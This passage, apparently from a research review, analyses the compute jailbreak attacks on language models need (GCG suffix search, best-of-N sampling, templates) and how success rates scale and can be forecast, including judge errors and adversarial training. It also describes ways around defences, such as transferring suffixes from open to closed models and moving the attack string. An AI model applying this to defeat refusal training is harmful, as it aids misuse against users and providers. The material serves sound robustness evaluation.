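On Llama 3.1 8B, asking 1,000 times without a suffix succeeded almost twice as often as GCG with one reply and nearly as often as GCG with 50. The search made a much larger difference on the Llama 2 model with recovery training, where 1,000 plain requests succeeded only 9% of the time. So sampling alone takes less compute if a model occasionally complies, but if it almost never does, the search has to make compliance more likely before sampling can find it.

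The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. Gemma 3 1B was less vulnerable to GCG than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply but more vulnerable with 50. The differences are only seven and eight requests out of 100, so this reversal might be chance. But the effect of extra replies varied widely, from 9 points with circuit breakers to 48 on Gemma, and a test with one reply can't reveal it.

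More replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Human raters agreed with 59% of its positive verdicts in the one-reply tests and with 54% in runs where it had flagged only one of many replies. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG with 50 replies still did far better after a correction for these errors. But the correction assumes that the errors are independent, and a judge that wrongly flags one reply may well wrongly flag others like it.

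The figure of 87 replies per GCG step leaves out the compute needed to judge them. If an 8-billion-parameter judge read 2,000 tokens for each reply, as in *Risk Under Pressure*, judging a reply would take more than eight times as much compute as writing it. One GCG step would then use only as much compute as nine judged replies. An evaluator who needs a verdict on every reply should count the judge's compute, but an attacker might use a smaller judge or just read the replies.

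### What FLOPs leave out

**Memory** sets a minimum hardware requirement that FLOPs don't measure. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion occupies 140. A search step on the larger model takes about nine times as many FLOPs and needs at least three 48-gigabyte graphics cards of the kind used in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead of one. Calculating a gradient takes more memory because the program has to keep the results of the forward pass. By the rule of thumb in *How To Scale Your Model*, these take only about half a gigabyte for 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 entries.

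**Parallelism** determines how long a given number of FLOPs takes. A processor can handle all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to generate a reply one token at a time, as an article in ACM Queue explains. For each new token, it reads all 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model, and for a single reply it does only about one operation per byte. When it checks many candidate suffixes together, it reuses each byte thousands of times. An attacker who generates 87 replies one after another will therefore wait much longer than for a GCG step with the same FLOP count. Generating the replies in a batch avoids much of that wait, because the processor uses each reading of the parameters for all of them.

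Processors also rarely reach their peak speed. Epoch AI measured utilization rates of 0.3 to 0.75 for most of the network designs it tested. On a processor with a peak of $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, a full GCG run of $4.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs would take about 76 minutes at a utilization of 0.3 and 31 minutes at 0.75. In *Risk Under Pressure*, ten GCG steps on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, and the other two attacks took 30 to 60 minutes.

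Access can matter more than compute. An attacker can't run GCG directly on a model whose weights are private, however much compute they have. They can search on an open model instead and hope that the suffix also works on the closed one. *Risk Under Pressure* simulated this by testing suffixes from the smallest Qwen2.5 model on Qwen3-8B, although its methods section names a different source model. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success levelled off within the ten search steps, so searching a little longer on the small model probably wouldn't have helped much. A company can also limit how many replies a customer requests or close the account, which makes sampling harder without changing the number of FLOPs it takes.

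The templates appear to need so little compute partly because people wrote them by trying ideas on earlier models, and the FLOP count excludes that work. GCG starts from a meaningless suffix, so the count includes its entire search. PAIR also benefits from past work, since it depends on a language model that someone else trained.

**Reuse** spreads the cost of a search over everything its result can do. Suppose a search costs $S$ and produces a suffix that the attacker tries on $m$ requests. If each try costs $r$ and succeeds with probability $q$, the average cost per success is

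$$\frac{S + mr}{qm} = \frac{S}{qm} + \frac{r}{q}$$

Finding a suffix that works on many requests takes more compute, because each candidate has to be checked on several of them. With 25 requests, a full GCG run on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about $10^{19}$ FLOPs. If the suffix then worked on 15% of 10,000 new requests, the compute per success would be about $7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, one-sixtieth of that for a full search on a single request. Anyone who copied the suffix from a public website would need compute only for the replies, about $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs per success, less than a quarter of that for one GCG step with 128 candidates.

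## Can success rates be extrapolated from small budgets?

The searches in *Risk Under Pressure* stopped after ten steps, and an attacker who continued might have done much better. Most predictions of success beyond a test's budget concern a simpler attack, in which each attempt is independent. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalization of a request, sampled one reply to each variation and stopped at the first harmful one. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With up to 10,000 variations, the attack succeeded on 78%.

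In this attack, each attempt is independent of the others, so the success rate depends only on how common successful variations are. The success rate of a guided search also depends on how well the search finds them. If one suffix in a million works, random draws take a million attempts on average, while GCG might find a working suffix in far fewer, or stall and never find one. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that an optimizer can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and can also miss common ones. Independent attempts are still a useful baseline because they show what an attacker achieves without guidance.

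The attempts also have to differ. If a model always picks its most likely next token, sending it the same prompt 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts, a ratio that ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 in its main tests. This check catches exact repeats, but 1,000 refusals that each differ by a word would pass it.

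### Why the average failure rate falls slowly

If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $N$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. The average of this chance over a set of requests can shrink much more slowly. Suppose half the requests in a test have $p = 0.1$ and the other half have $p = 0.001$. The table shows how often all $N$ attempts fail, and the prediction if every request had the average success rate of 0.0505.

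| Attempts | Requests with p = 0.1 | Requests with p = 0.001 | Average failure | Predicted from average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 18% | under 0.01% |

After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded, and almost all the remaining failures are hard requests. The average success rate comes mostly from the easy requests, so it is a poor predictor of the results of further attempts.

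Estimating $p$ separately for each request doesn't solve the problem when the budget is small. After 100 attempts, 90% of the hard requests have no successes, so their estimated rate is zero. Extrapolating from these estimates would give an average failure rate of still 45% after 1,000 attempts, when the true rate would be 18%.

When requests span many levels of difficulty, their average failure rate after $N$ attempts can follow a power law. It is then proportional to $N^{-b}$, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After $N$ attempts, most requests whose per-attempt success probability $p$ is well above $1/N$ have succeeded, and most with $p$ well below $1/N$ have not. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with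 $p$ below $1/N$. If that share is proportional to $N^{-b}$ for large $N$, so is the failure rate. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law that continues indefinitely requires ever harder requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that failure in Hughes and colleagues' data fell exponentially for each request, as expected, while the average across requests usually followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B, however, the average fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model had succeeded within the budget, so no extremely hard requests slowed the decline.

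### Forecasts from power laws

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b}$$

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the failure rate. Predictions of the success rate after 10,000 variations, based on the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For attacks through images and speech, predicted up to 7,200 variations, the errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best. Errors by the judge also distorted some curves, because the attack stopped when the judge flagged a reply. If a human later rejected that verdict, the request counted as a failure even though further attempts might have succeeded.

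Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a power law by assuming that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $p^{b-1}(1-p)^{d-1}$. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives, for large $N$,

$$\text{failure}(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(b+d)}{\Gamma(d)}\, N^{-b}$$

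where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They choose $b$ and $d$ to fit the number of successes on every request at once, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as probably hard rather than impossible. Their most accurate forecast starts from the failure rate measured after $n$ attempts and uses only $b$:

$$\text{failure}(N) \approx \text{failure}(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}$$

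If 26% of requests have failed after 100 attempts and $b$ is 0.4, about 10% should still have failed after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points when estimating $p$ separately for each request. But ten of the twelve true success rates were above 87%, which left little room for large errors in points. In one case, the forecast failure rate was 3.6% and the true rate was 1.3%, so the forecast was off by only 2.3 points but was nearly three times the true rate. Nine of the twelve forecasts of success were too low and two were too high. Together with Hughes and colleagues' underestimates, this suggests that the failure rate falls somewhat faster than a power law would imply.

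Attacks can also rank differently at small budgets than at large ones. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than suffixes from a model trained to write them, but were ahead by the fifteenth.

Forecasting the number of attempts needed for a given success rate is harder, because a small error in $b$ has a large effect. In the example above, reaching 95% success takes about 6,200 attempts if $b$ is 0.4 and about 11,000 if it is 0.35. Feng and colleagues published three such forecasts, all within 20% of the true number, but they used 200 attempts to predict totals of 223 to 484. They also caution that $b$ and $d$ depend on the set of requests as well as on the model and attack, so a forecast may not hold for other requests.

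Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the most dangerous prompt among a large number is to succeed. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a chosen harmful output and wrote $p_{\max}(n)$ for the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They found that $-\log p_{\max}(n)$ falls roughly as a power of $n$. For example, if $p_{\max}$ is one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts, extrapolating gives about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

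Misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across a wider range of forecasts, fitting only the ten highest probabilities underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while fitting a bell curve to all the prompts on a transformed scale did so 72% of the time. A curve can fit most of the data well and still be wrong at the extremes. Forecasts of the failure rate have the same problem at the lowest probabilities, because they depend on the hardest requests, which a small test measures least accurately.

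### A crossover to exponential decay

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that a strong attack changes the law itself. Their formula is

$$\text{failure}(N) \approx C\, N^{-\nu}\, e^{-\mu N}$$

If $\mu$ is zero, some requests come arbitrarily close to never succeeding, and the formula is a power law. If $\mu$ is above zero, even the hardest request succeeds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\mu}$ on each attempt, and the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than the power law. With $\mu = 0.01$, that minimum probability is about 1%, and the exponential factor is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.005% after 1,000.

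They sampled replies repeatedly, both without a suffix and with attack text found in advance by GCG or AutoDAN. On Llama 3.2 3B, the attack made failure fall faster than a power law. On a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve under attack stayed close to a power law. They attribute the difference to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

To explain the crossover, they use a spin glass, a model from physics in which many two-way switches influence one another with random strengths. In their version, a reply is a string of values $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, with energy

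$$H(\sigma) = -\sum_{e} J_e \prod_{i \in e} \sigma_i$$

where each $e$ is a group of positions and $J_e$ is a random number that depends on the prompt. Lower-energy replies are more likely, and they fall into separate clusters called basins. Halder and colleagues label the most probable basins unsafe and represent an attack as a bias towards them. A weak bias leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law, while a strong one gives every prompt some minimum chance of an unsafe reply.

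The model shows how both kinds of curve could arise, but it greatly simplifies language, and the curves could have other causes. Its rugged landscape also consists of possible replies to a fixed prompt, so we can't use it to infer how rugged the landscape of a suffix search is.

### The barrier model

Marco Biroli, a physicist at the University of Chicago, rejects both a fixed exponent and the claim that the law changes. In *Escaping Alignment*, he treats a harmful reply as an escape over a barrier. For variation $a$ of request $i$, the probability that one reply is harmful is

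$$p_{i,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_i - \eta_{i,a}/T}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a barrier common to all variations of the request, and $\eta_{i,a}$ is an extra barrier that differs between variations. $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens. The extra barriers are random draws from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\beta_i$, so a request with a high $\beta_i$ has mostly low extra barriers.

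Requests differ in $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, and five parameters describe how:

- $\mu_\alpha$ is the average of the fixed barrier, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is its spread across requests.
- $\mu_\beta$ is the average of $\log \beta_i$, which measures how susceptible requests are to variations, and $\sigma_\beta$ is its spread.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the fixed barrier and $\log \beta_i$.

Averaging over variations gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

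$$\bar p_i = e^{-\alpha_i}\,\frac{\beta_i T}{1+\beta_i T} = e^{-E_i}$$

For example, with $\alpha_i = 2$, $\beta_i = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, the chance is 4.5% and the effective barrier $E_i$ is 3.1. If the attacker samples one reply to each variation, only $E_i$ matters, and the failure rate is approximately the average of $\exp(-N e^{-E_i})$ over all requests.

A request typically succeeds after about $e^{E_i}$ attempts, so the requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts are mostly those with $E_i$ above $\log N$. In the barrier model, $E_i$ roughly follows a bell curve. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, 58% of requests have a barrier above $\log 100$, 17% above $\log 1{,}000$ and 1.8% above $\log 10{,}000$. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts therefore leaves 29% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves only 10%. Under a power law, both shares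 would be the same. The exponent of a power law fitted near $N$ therefore keeps rising as $N$ grows, roughly in proportion to $\log N$ when $N$ is large.

The barriers also depend on the strength of the attack. In Qwen2.5 7B, safety training raised the average effective barrier from 0.72 to 4.40, which corresponds to a fall in single-attempt success from 49% to 1.2%. But doubling the strength of the random variations on the 3-billion-parameter version lowered its average barrier from 6.8 to 3.0. The five numbers apply to a model under a particular attack, so a fair comparison between models requires attacks of similar strength.

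### From 100 variations to 10,000

Biroli tested the forecasts on those two Qwen2.5 chat models with 400 harmful requests from AdvBench. He made 100 variations of each request, sampled 300 replies to each variation and fitted the five parameters. He then compared the forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 variations with one reply each. The table gives the typical factor by which each method misjudged the failure rate beyond 100 variations, under each of two judges and under a rule that both must agree.

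| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Granite Guardian | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| 3B, HarmBench judge | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| 3B, both agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 7B, Granite Guardian | 1.23 | 1.94 | 2.0 |
| 7B, HarmBench judge | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.6 |
| 7B, both agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.4 |

The barrier model performed best in every comparison. It also predicted better than the Beta distribution when Biroli fitted both to half the requests and tested them on the other half, although in the worst case its predictions were still off by a factor of nearly three.

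Under the Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first, roughly as $bN/(N+d)$, before levelling off at $b$, so a rising exponent alone does not rule that distribution out. The shape of the rise is more informative. The next table gives the exponent on the 7B model under the HarmBench judge. The last column uses the values of $b$ and $d$ that match the measurements at 30 and 3,000 attempts.

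| Attempts | Measured | Barrier model | Matched Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The matched Beta distribution predicts an exponent that rises too quickly and then levels off. The measured exponent is still rising at 3,000 attempts, as the barrier model predicts.

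However, the fit used 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the run it predicted. The test shows that results for 100 variations can predict results for 10,000, but not that this method saves computation. The variations were also made by adding random noise to the embeddings, so nobody could type them. Biroli found that the same formula fitted random spelling changes, but only with up to 100 variations of 100 requests.

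Even an accurate forecast of a judge's verdicts can also be a poor forecast of harm, because judges make mistakes. On the 3B model, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of replies and the HarmBench judge 0.3%. When Biroli labelled a sample by hand without seeing the verdicts, he found that only 14% of Granite Guardian's positive verdicts and 79% of the HarmBench judge's were correct. Of 96 replies that both judges had passed, he found 3 at least partly harmful. Since both judges had passed 95% of all replies, this implies that they missed about 119,000 harmful replies, while at least one of them caught about 29,000. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three cases, but even the low end of its margin of error puts the number missed above the number caught.

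### How a finite test set creates a crossover

A test with $P$ requests always ends in exponential decay, because one of them is the hardest. Once all the others have succeeded, the failure rate is

$$\frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{P}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the hardest request's chance of success on each attempt. In the earlier example with two kinds of request, none is harder than $p = 0.001$, so failure falls from 18% after 1,000 attempts to 0.002% after 10,000. A larger sample of real requests would probably include some harder ones, which would keep the average up for longer. With 400 requests, any failure rate below 0.25% represents less than one whole request and is weak evidence about requests in general.

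Biroli argues that this could explain the crossover Halder and colleagues reported. On the 3B model, with Granite Guardian as the judge, the measured curve diverged from the barrier model's prediction somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. When he repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the curves for larger subsets followed the prediction for longer. With the stricter HarmBench judge, he estimates that the curve would diverge at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the run.

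The early break with Granite Guardian seems to come largely from the judge's false positives. Biroli labelled 97 of its positive verdicts on the 20 hardest requests and found only 2 correct. He estimates that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the replies to these requests. At that rate, a request that never gets a harmful reply still has a 76% chance of counting as a success within 100 attempts, and a 99% chance within 300.

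Halder and colleagues used attack text found by a search, while Biroli used random noise, so these results don't refute Halder and colleagues. But text found by a search can raise the success rate on every request, including the hardest one in the test. The exponential would then appear after fewer attempts, even if harder requests existed outside the test. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with many more requests would help separate the explanations. The crossover should move to a larger number of attempts if the test set is causing it, and stay roughly where it is if the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success.

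### Why the laws don't apply to GCG

Halder and colleagues used GCG only to find a suffix before the sampling began, so $N$ in their formula counts replies, not search steps. Biroli excludes GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR because his model requires the attacker to draw every variation independently from the same distribution.

Each GCG step starts from the suffix that the previous step left behind. Write $h_t$ for the chance that step $t$ succeeds, given that all earlier steps failed. The chance that a run fails for $t$ steps is

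$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-h_s)$$

For independent attempts on one request, $h_s$ is always $p$. In a guided search, it can rise as the loss falls or drop to almost zero if the search stalls. Suppose $h_s$ is 0.5% on each of the first 100 steps, which leaves 61% of runs without a success. If it then rises to 2%, only 8% of runs will still be without one after 200 steps. If it instead drops to zero, the figure will stay at 61%. The expected number of successes in the first 100 steps is the same in both cases, so no formula can tell them apart from that number alone.

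In real searches, extra steps sometimes raise the success rate a lot and sometimes raise it little or not at all. In a comparison of search objectives, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on two defended models and sampled 50 replies to each suffix. With the usual objective, the success rate on Llama 3 with circuit breakers rose from 7% after five steps to 11% after 250, while on Llama 2 with recovery training it rose from 4% to 52%. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* reports that giving ordinary GCG thousands of extra steps did not raise its success rate, and that most of its runs still failed. A variant that attacked the model's training checkpoints in order did much better, and almost half of its successes took fewer than 1,000 steps in total.

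Biroli's own experiments show that guided search can succeed far more often than random sampling. On 30 requests, replies to prompts with random noise were harmful 5.6% of the time. He then used a gradient to turn the noise in a favourable direction without changing its length, and the rate rose to 38.1%. The altered noise was exactly as probable under random sampling as the original, but random draws would rarely land in such a favourable direction. A law fitted to random draws describes typical results, so it may not predict the success rate of a guided search, which looks for exceptions.

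For some other attacks, the steps may be closer to independent attempts. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts at each step with the first one and found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved their prompts. The other attacks seem to gain mainly from trying more prompts, so a repeated-sampling law might describe them reasonably well.

Such a law could also apply to GCG if each attempt were a complete run from a fresh random start, as in the restart formula. It would then predict the benefit of more restarts, but not of longer runs.

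*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) and *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fit curves of success rate against compute for guided searches. A law comparable to the barrier model would also have to describe how the loss changes from step to step (including how often the search stalls) and how likely a suffix with a given loss is to produce a harmful reply.

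Fitting the law would take several runs per request from different starts, because a single failed run could reflect either a hard request or bad luck. Researchers would need to record the exact loss at every step, sample many replies to the current suffix and check the judge's verdicts by hand. Beyer and colleagues already saved and sampled the prompts from every step, and Tan and colleagues ran GCG ten times per request, but a fit requires both kinds of data from the same searches. The runs should also continue well past the first long stall, and the analysis should treat those that reach the step limit as unfinished, since they might have succeeded later. The fitted law would then have to predict the results of longer runs, on requests left out of the fit, better than a repeated-sampling law fitted to the same short runs.

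## How far can the compute an attacker needs be forecast?

Each step of a guided search depends on the one before, so forecasting the compute it needs requires measurements of guided searches. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* contains one of the largest sets of these measurements. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and also measured how much compute a defender used to resist the attacks. Most of the models were classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing a reply.

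### Success against compute

Howe and colleagues took two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and replaced each model's output layer with one that assigns one of two labels. They trained the resulting classifiers on six tasks. Two fairly easy tasks were spotting spam and telling whether a film review was positive. Two harder tasks were judging which of two conversations was more helpful and which was more harmless. The two artificial tasks were checking whether two passwords matched and telling which of two words was longer. For a seventh task, StrongREJECT, they gave harmful requests to ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models and used GPT-4o as the judge.

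An attack on a classifier succeeded if it changed a correct label to the wrong one. On StrongREJECT, the researchers counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack. Their main attack was GCG with a ten-token suffix and 128 candidates per step.

Larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no clear difference.

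The effect of attack compute was much more regular. Howe and colleagues fitted the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, with a power law. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute used,

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = B\,\kappa^{a}$$

The success rate grows roughly as $\kappa^{a}$ when success is rare, and the failure rate shrinks as $\kappa^{-a}$ when failure is rare. The second relation is much like the power laws for repeated sampling, although $\kappa$ here measures a guided search.

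The exponent $a$ determines how far a small test can be extrapolated. Raising the success rate from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by 49. That takes 7 times as much compute if $a$ is 2, 49 times if it is 1, and about 2,400 times if it is 0.5. A modest error in the exponent can change the forecast by a large factor.

The fitted exponent was usually lower for larger models when compute was measured as a fraction of each model's original training compute. The researchers warn that the fits can mislead. In the graph for the harmlessness task, larger Qwen2.5 models looked more resistant to extra compute, but their fitted exponents rose with size.

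The average can also be smooth even if some searches stalled while others succeeded, as in the GCG runs described earlier. The attacks on the adversarially trained models ran for up to 128 steps, about a quarter of GCG's original 500, so forecasting longer runs would require assuming that the trend continues.

### When both sides use more compute

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack from 8 GCG steps in the first rounds to 64 in the last.

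Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, the attack uses about $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs on one email, and the adversarial training uses about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs to protect every email.

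To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much attack compute $A$ would give a 2% success rate after each amount of defence compute $D$. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lay close to a straight line with slope $s$, or

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

For every model size they studied, $s$ was below 1, so if the defender doubles the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needs less than double the compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If $s$ were 0.5, to take a hypothetical value, the attacker would need 41% more compute, and the defender would have to use 100 times as much to force the attacker to use ten times as much.

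Even with a slope below 1, the attacker can use more compute in total than the defender, because the defender trains a model once while the attacker repeats the search for each new input unless a suffix can be reused. Defence can still succeed, because $A$ rises with $D$ and can eventually exceed a particular attacker's budget.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, likely because larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness. Each step also takes more compute on a larger model, but that doesn't explain the change because it affects both sides about equally. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it.

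That extrapolation goes well beyond the data. The smallest Pythia models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through only five, so the lines for the largest models are based on very few points. A better method of adversarial training could also help the defender. The relaxed attacks described earlier produce training examples with far less compute than GCG. If they reduce compute by the same factor at every scale and protect equally well, they would lower the defender's compute without changing the slope.

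The slope also depends on the attacker using the kind of attack the defender trained against. Training against GCG protected the classifiers from BEAST, a weaker attack. When the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, training didn't reliably protect models of any size. An attacker who can choose where the string goes may therefore avoid much of the extra compute that training was meant to impose.

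### From classifiers to refusal

An attack on a two-label classifier succeeds exactly when the loss on the wrong label falls below ln 2, because that label's probability then exceeds one half. But in a chat model, a suffix can make the target opening likely without getting the model to comply, so a curve that predicts loss well may still predict harmful replies badly.

The classifiers were also much easier to attack. On the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, Howe and colleagues used only two GCG steps to compare model sizes because longer attacks would have succeeded too often to show a difference. Even without an attack, no model reached 75% accuracy on these tasks, so many of the correct classifications were probably made with low confidence. A well-trained chat model usually refuses a harmful request with high confidence, so the search has to change the model's output probabilities by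 more.

On StrongREJECT, the only task with written replies, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. The researchers attribute this to the models' safety training, because increasing size without such training had given mixed results on the classifiers. They didn't measure how attack and defence compute trade off for chat models. More search probably also makes attacks on refusal more successful, but there is little reason to expect the same exponents or slope.

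The results apply more directly to safety filters, the classifiers that companies use to check requests and replies. An attacker may have to get past both the filter and the chat model's refusal training. If one in ten suffixes that work on the chat model also passes the filter, and the attacker can only find those by trial and error, the filter multiplies the expected compute by ten. A search that optimizes against both at once might need much less compute.

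### A simple forecast

Without a reliable curve for refusal, a forecast can start from the restart formula, in which the expected cost is the cost of a run divided by its chance of success. Writing out the cost of a run, and allowing for better algorithms, gives

$$F = \frac{c \times n}{p \times g}$$

Here $c$ is the number of FLOPs per step, $n$ the number of steps per run, $p$ the chance that a run succeeds, and $g$ the factor by which a better algorithm reduces the compute needed.

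For a model with 8 billion parameters and 128 candidates per step, the compute per step, $c$, is about $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs. A run of 500 steps then takes $10^{17}$ FLOPs. If 20% of runs succeed, the attacker needs five runs on average, or $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. An algorithm ten times as efficient reduces this average to $5 \times 10^{16}$. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs 14 runs, or $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs without the more efficient algorithm.

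A tenfold error in any input changes the forecast tenfold, so the least accurately known inputs matter most. The table varies one input at a time, starting from the forecast of $5 \times 10^{16}$. The ranges are rough judgements for an open model of this size.

| Input | Range | Forecast in FLOPs | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per step | $10^{14}$ to $8 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ to $2 \times 10^{17}$ | 8 |
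| Steps per run | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ | 10 |
| Success per run | 80% to 0.1% | $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ | 800 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 100 to 1 | $5 \times 10^{15}$ to $5 \times 10^{17}$ | 100 |

If the errors in the four inputs were independent, uncertainty about the chance of success would account for about 59% of the variance in the logarithm of the forecast, compared with 28% for better algorithms and 13% for the other two inputs together. The forecast would span a factor of about 6,000.

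Longer runs succeed more often, so doubling the run length $n$ also raises the success rate $p$ and may leave the forecast almost unchanged. If 20% of 500-step runs succeed and 36% of 1,000-step runs do, the expected number of steps to a success rises only from 2,500 to about 2,800. An evaluator should therefore measure $p$ at the run length used in the forecast.

Measuring a low $p$ takes a lot of compute. If 20 runs on a request all fail, the evaluator has used $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs and can say with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below 14%. That implies an attacker using this search method would need at least seven runs on average, but it doesn't establish an upper limit. Showing that $p$ is below 1% takes about 300 failed runs, or $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs.

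The number of FLOPs per step is the easiest input to estimate, because it follows from the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of candidates. It is still uncertain for closed models, since companies often don't publish parameter counts.

### Better algorithms

The gain $g$ is the hardest input to forecast because it depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that optimizers designed by AI agents reached about ten times lower loss than tuned versions of earlier methods with the same compute.

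A tenfold reduction in loss doesn't necessarily mean an attacker needs a tenth of the compute. Suppose the loss under an old method falls with compute $\kappa$ in proportion to $\kappa^{-\beta}$. To reach a loss ten times lower, the old method would need ten times the compute if $\beta$ is 1, and 100 times if it is 0.5. If the old method stalls before reaching that loss, extra compute wouldn't help. If its loss was already low enough to make the model comply, the improvement might barely reduce the compute an attacker needs. The tenfold gain in the worked example is therefore an assumption.

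The gain from a better algorithm also varies between requests. It can't reduce the number of restarts by much on requests that GCG already solves in most runs, but it can reduce the number from thousands to a few on requests that GCG almost never solves. A gain measured on easy requests will therefore underestimate the gain on hard ones.

### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

If an attack succeeds with $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, the cheapest possible attack needs at most that much. Write $C_m$ for the compute that method $m$ needs. The cheapest attack needs

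$$C^{*} = \min_m C_m$$

where the minimum covers every method, including those that nobody has tried. Testing another method can lower the smallest measured cost or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

A lower bound on the compute an attacker needs would require proof that no method works with less, and nobody has such a proof for a real chat model. As explained earlier, neither NP-completeness nor a failed search provides one.

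The upper bound holds only for the model and request tested, and for an attacker with the same access. It can be invalid if the judge counts a harmless reply as a success, because that reply doesn't show that the attack works. A bound averaged over several runs also has a margin of error.

Other kinds of attack often need less compute than GCG, as the templates in *Risk Under Pressure* did. An attacker who has the weights may not need to search for a prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal training from open-weight models. For these models, the compute needed to find a suffix is useful for studying the landscape but is a poor measure of how much protection refusal training gives.

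### Reuse and access

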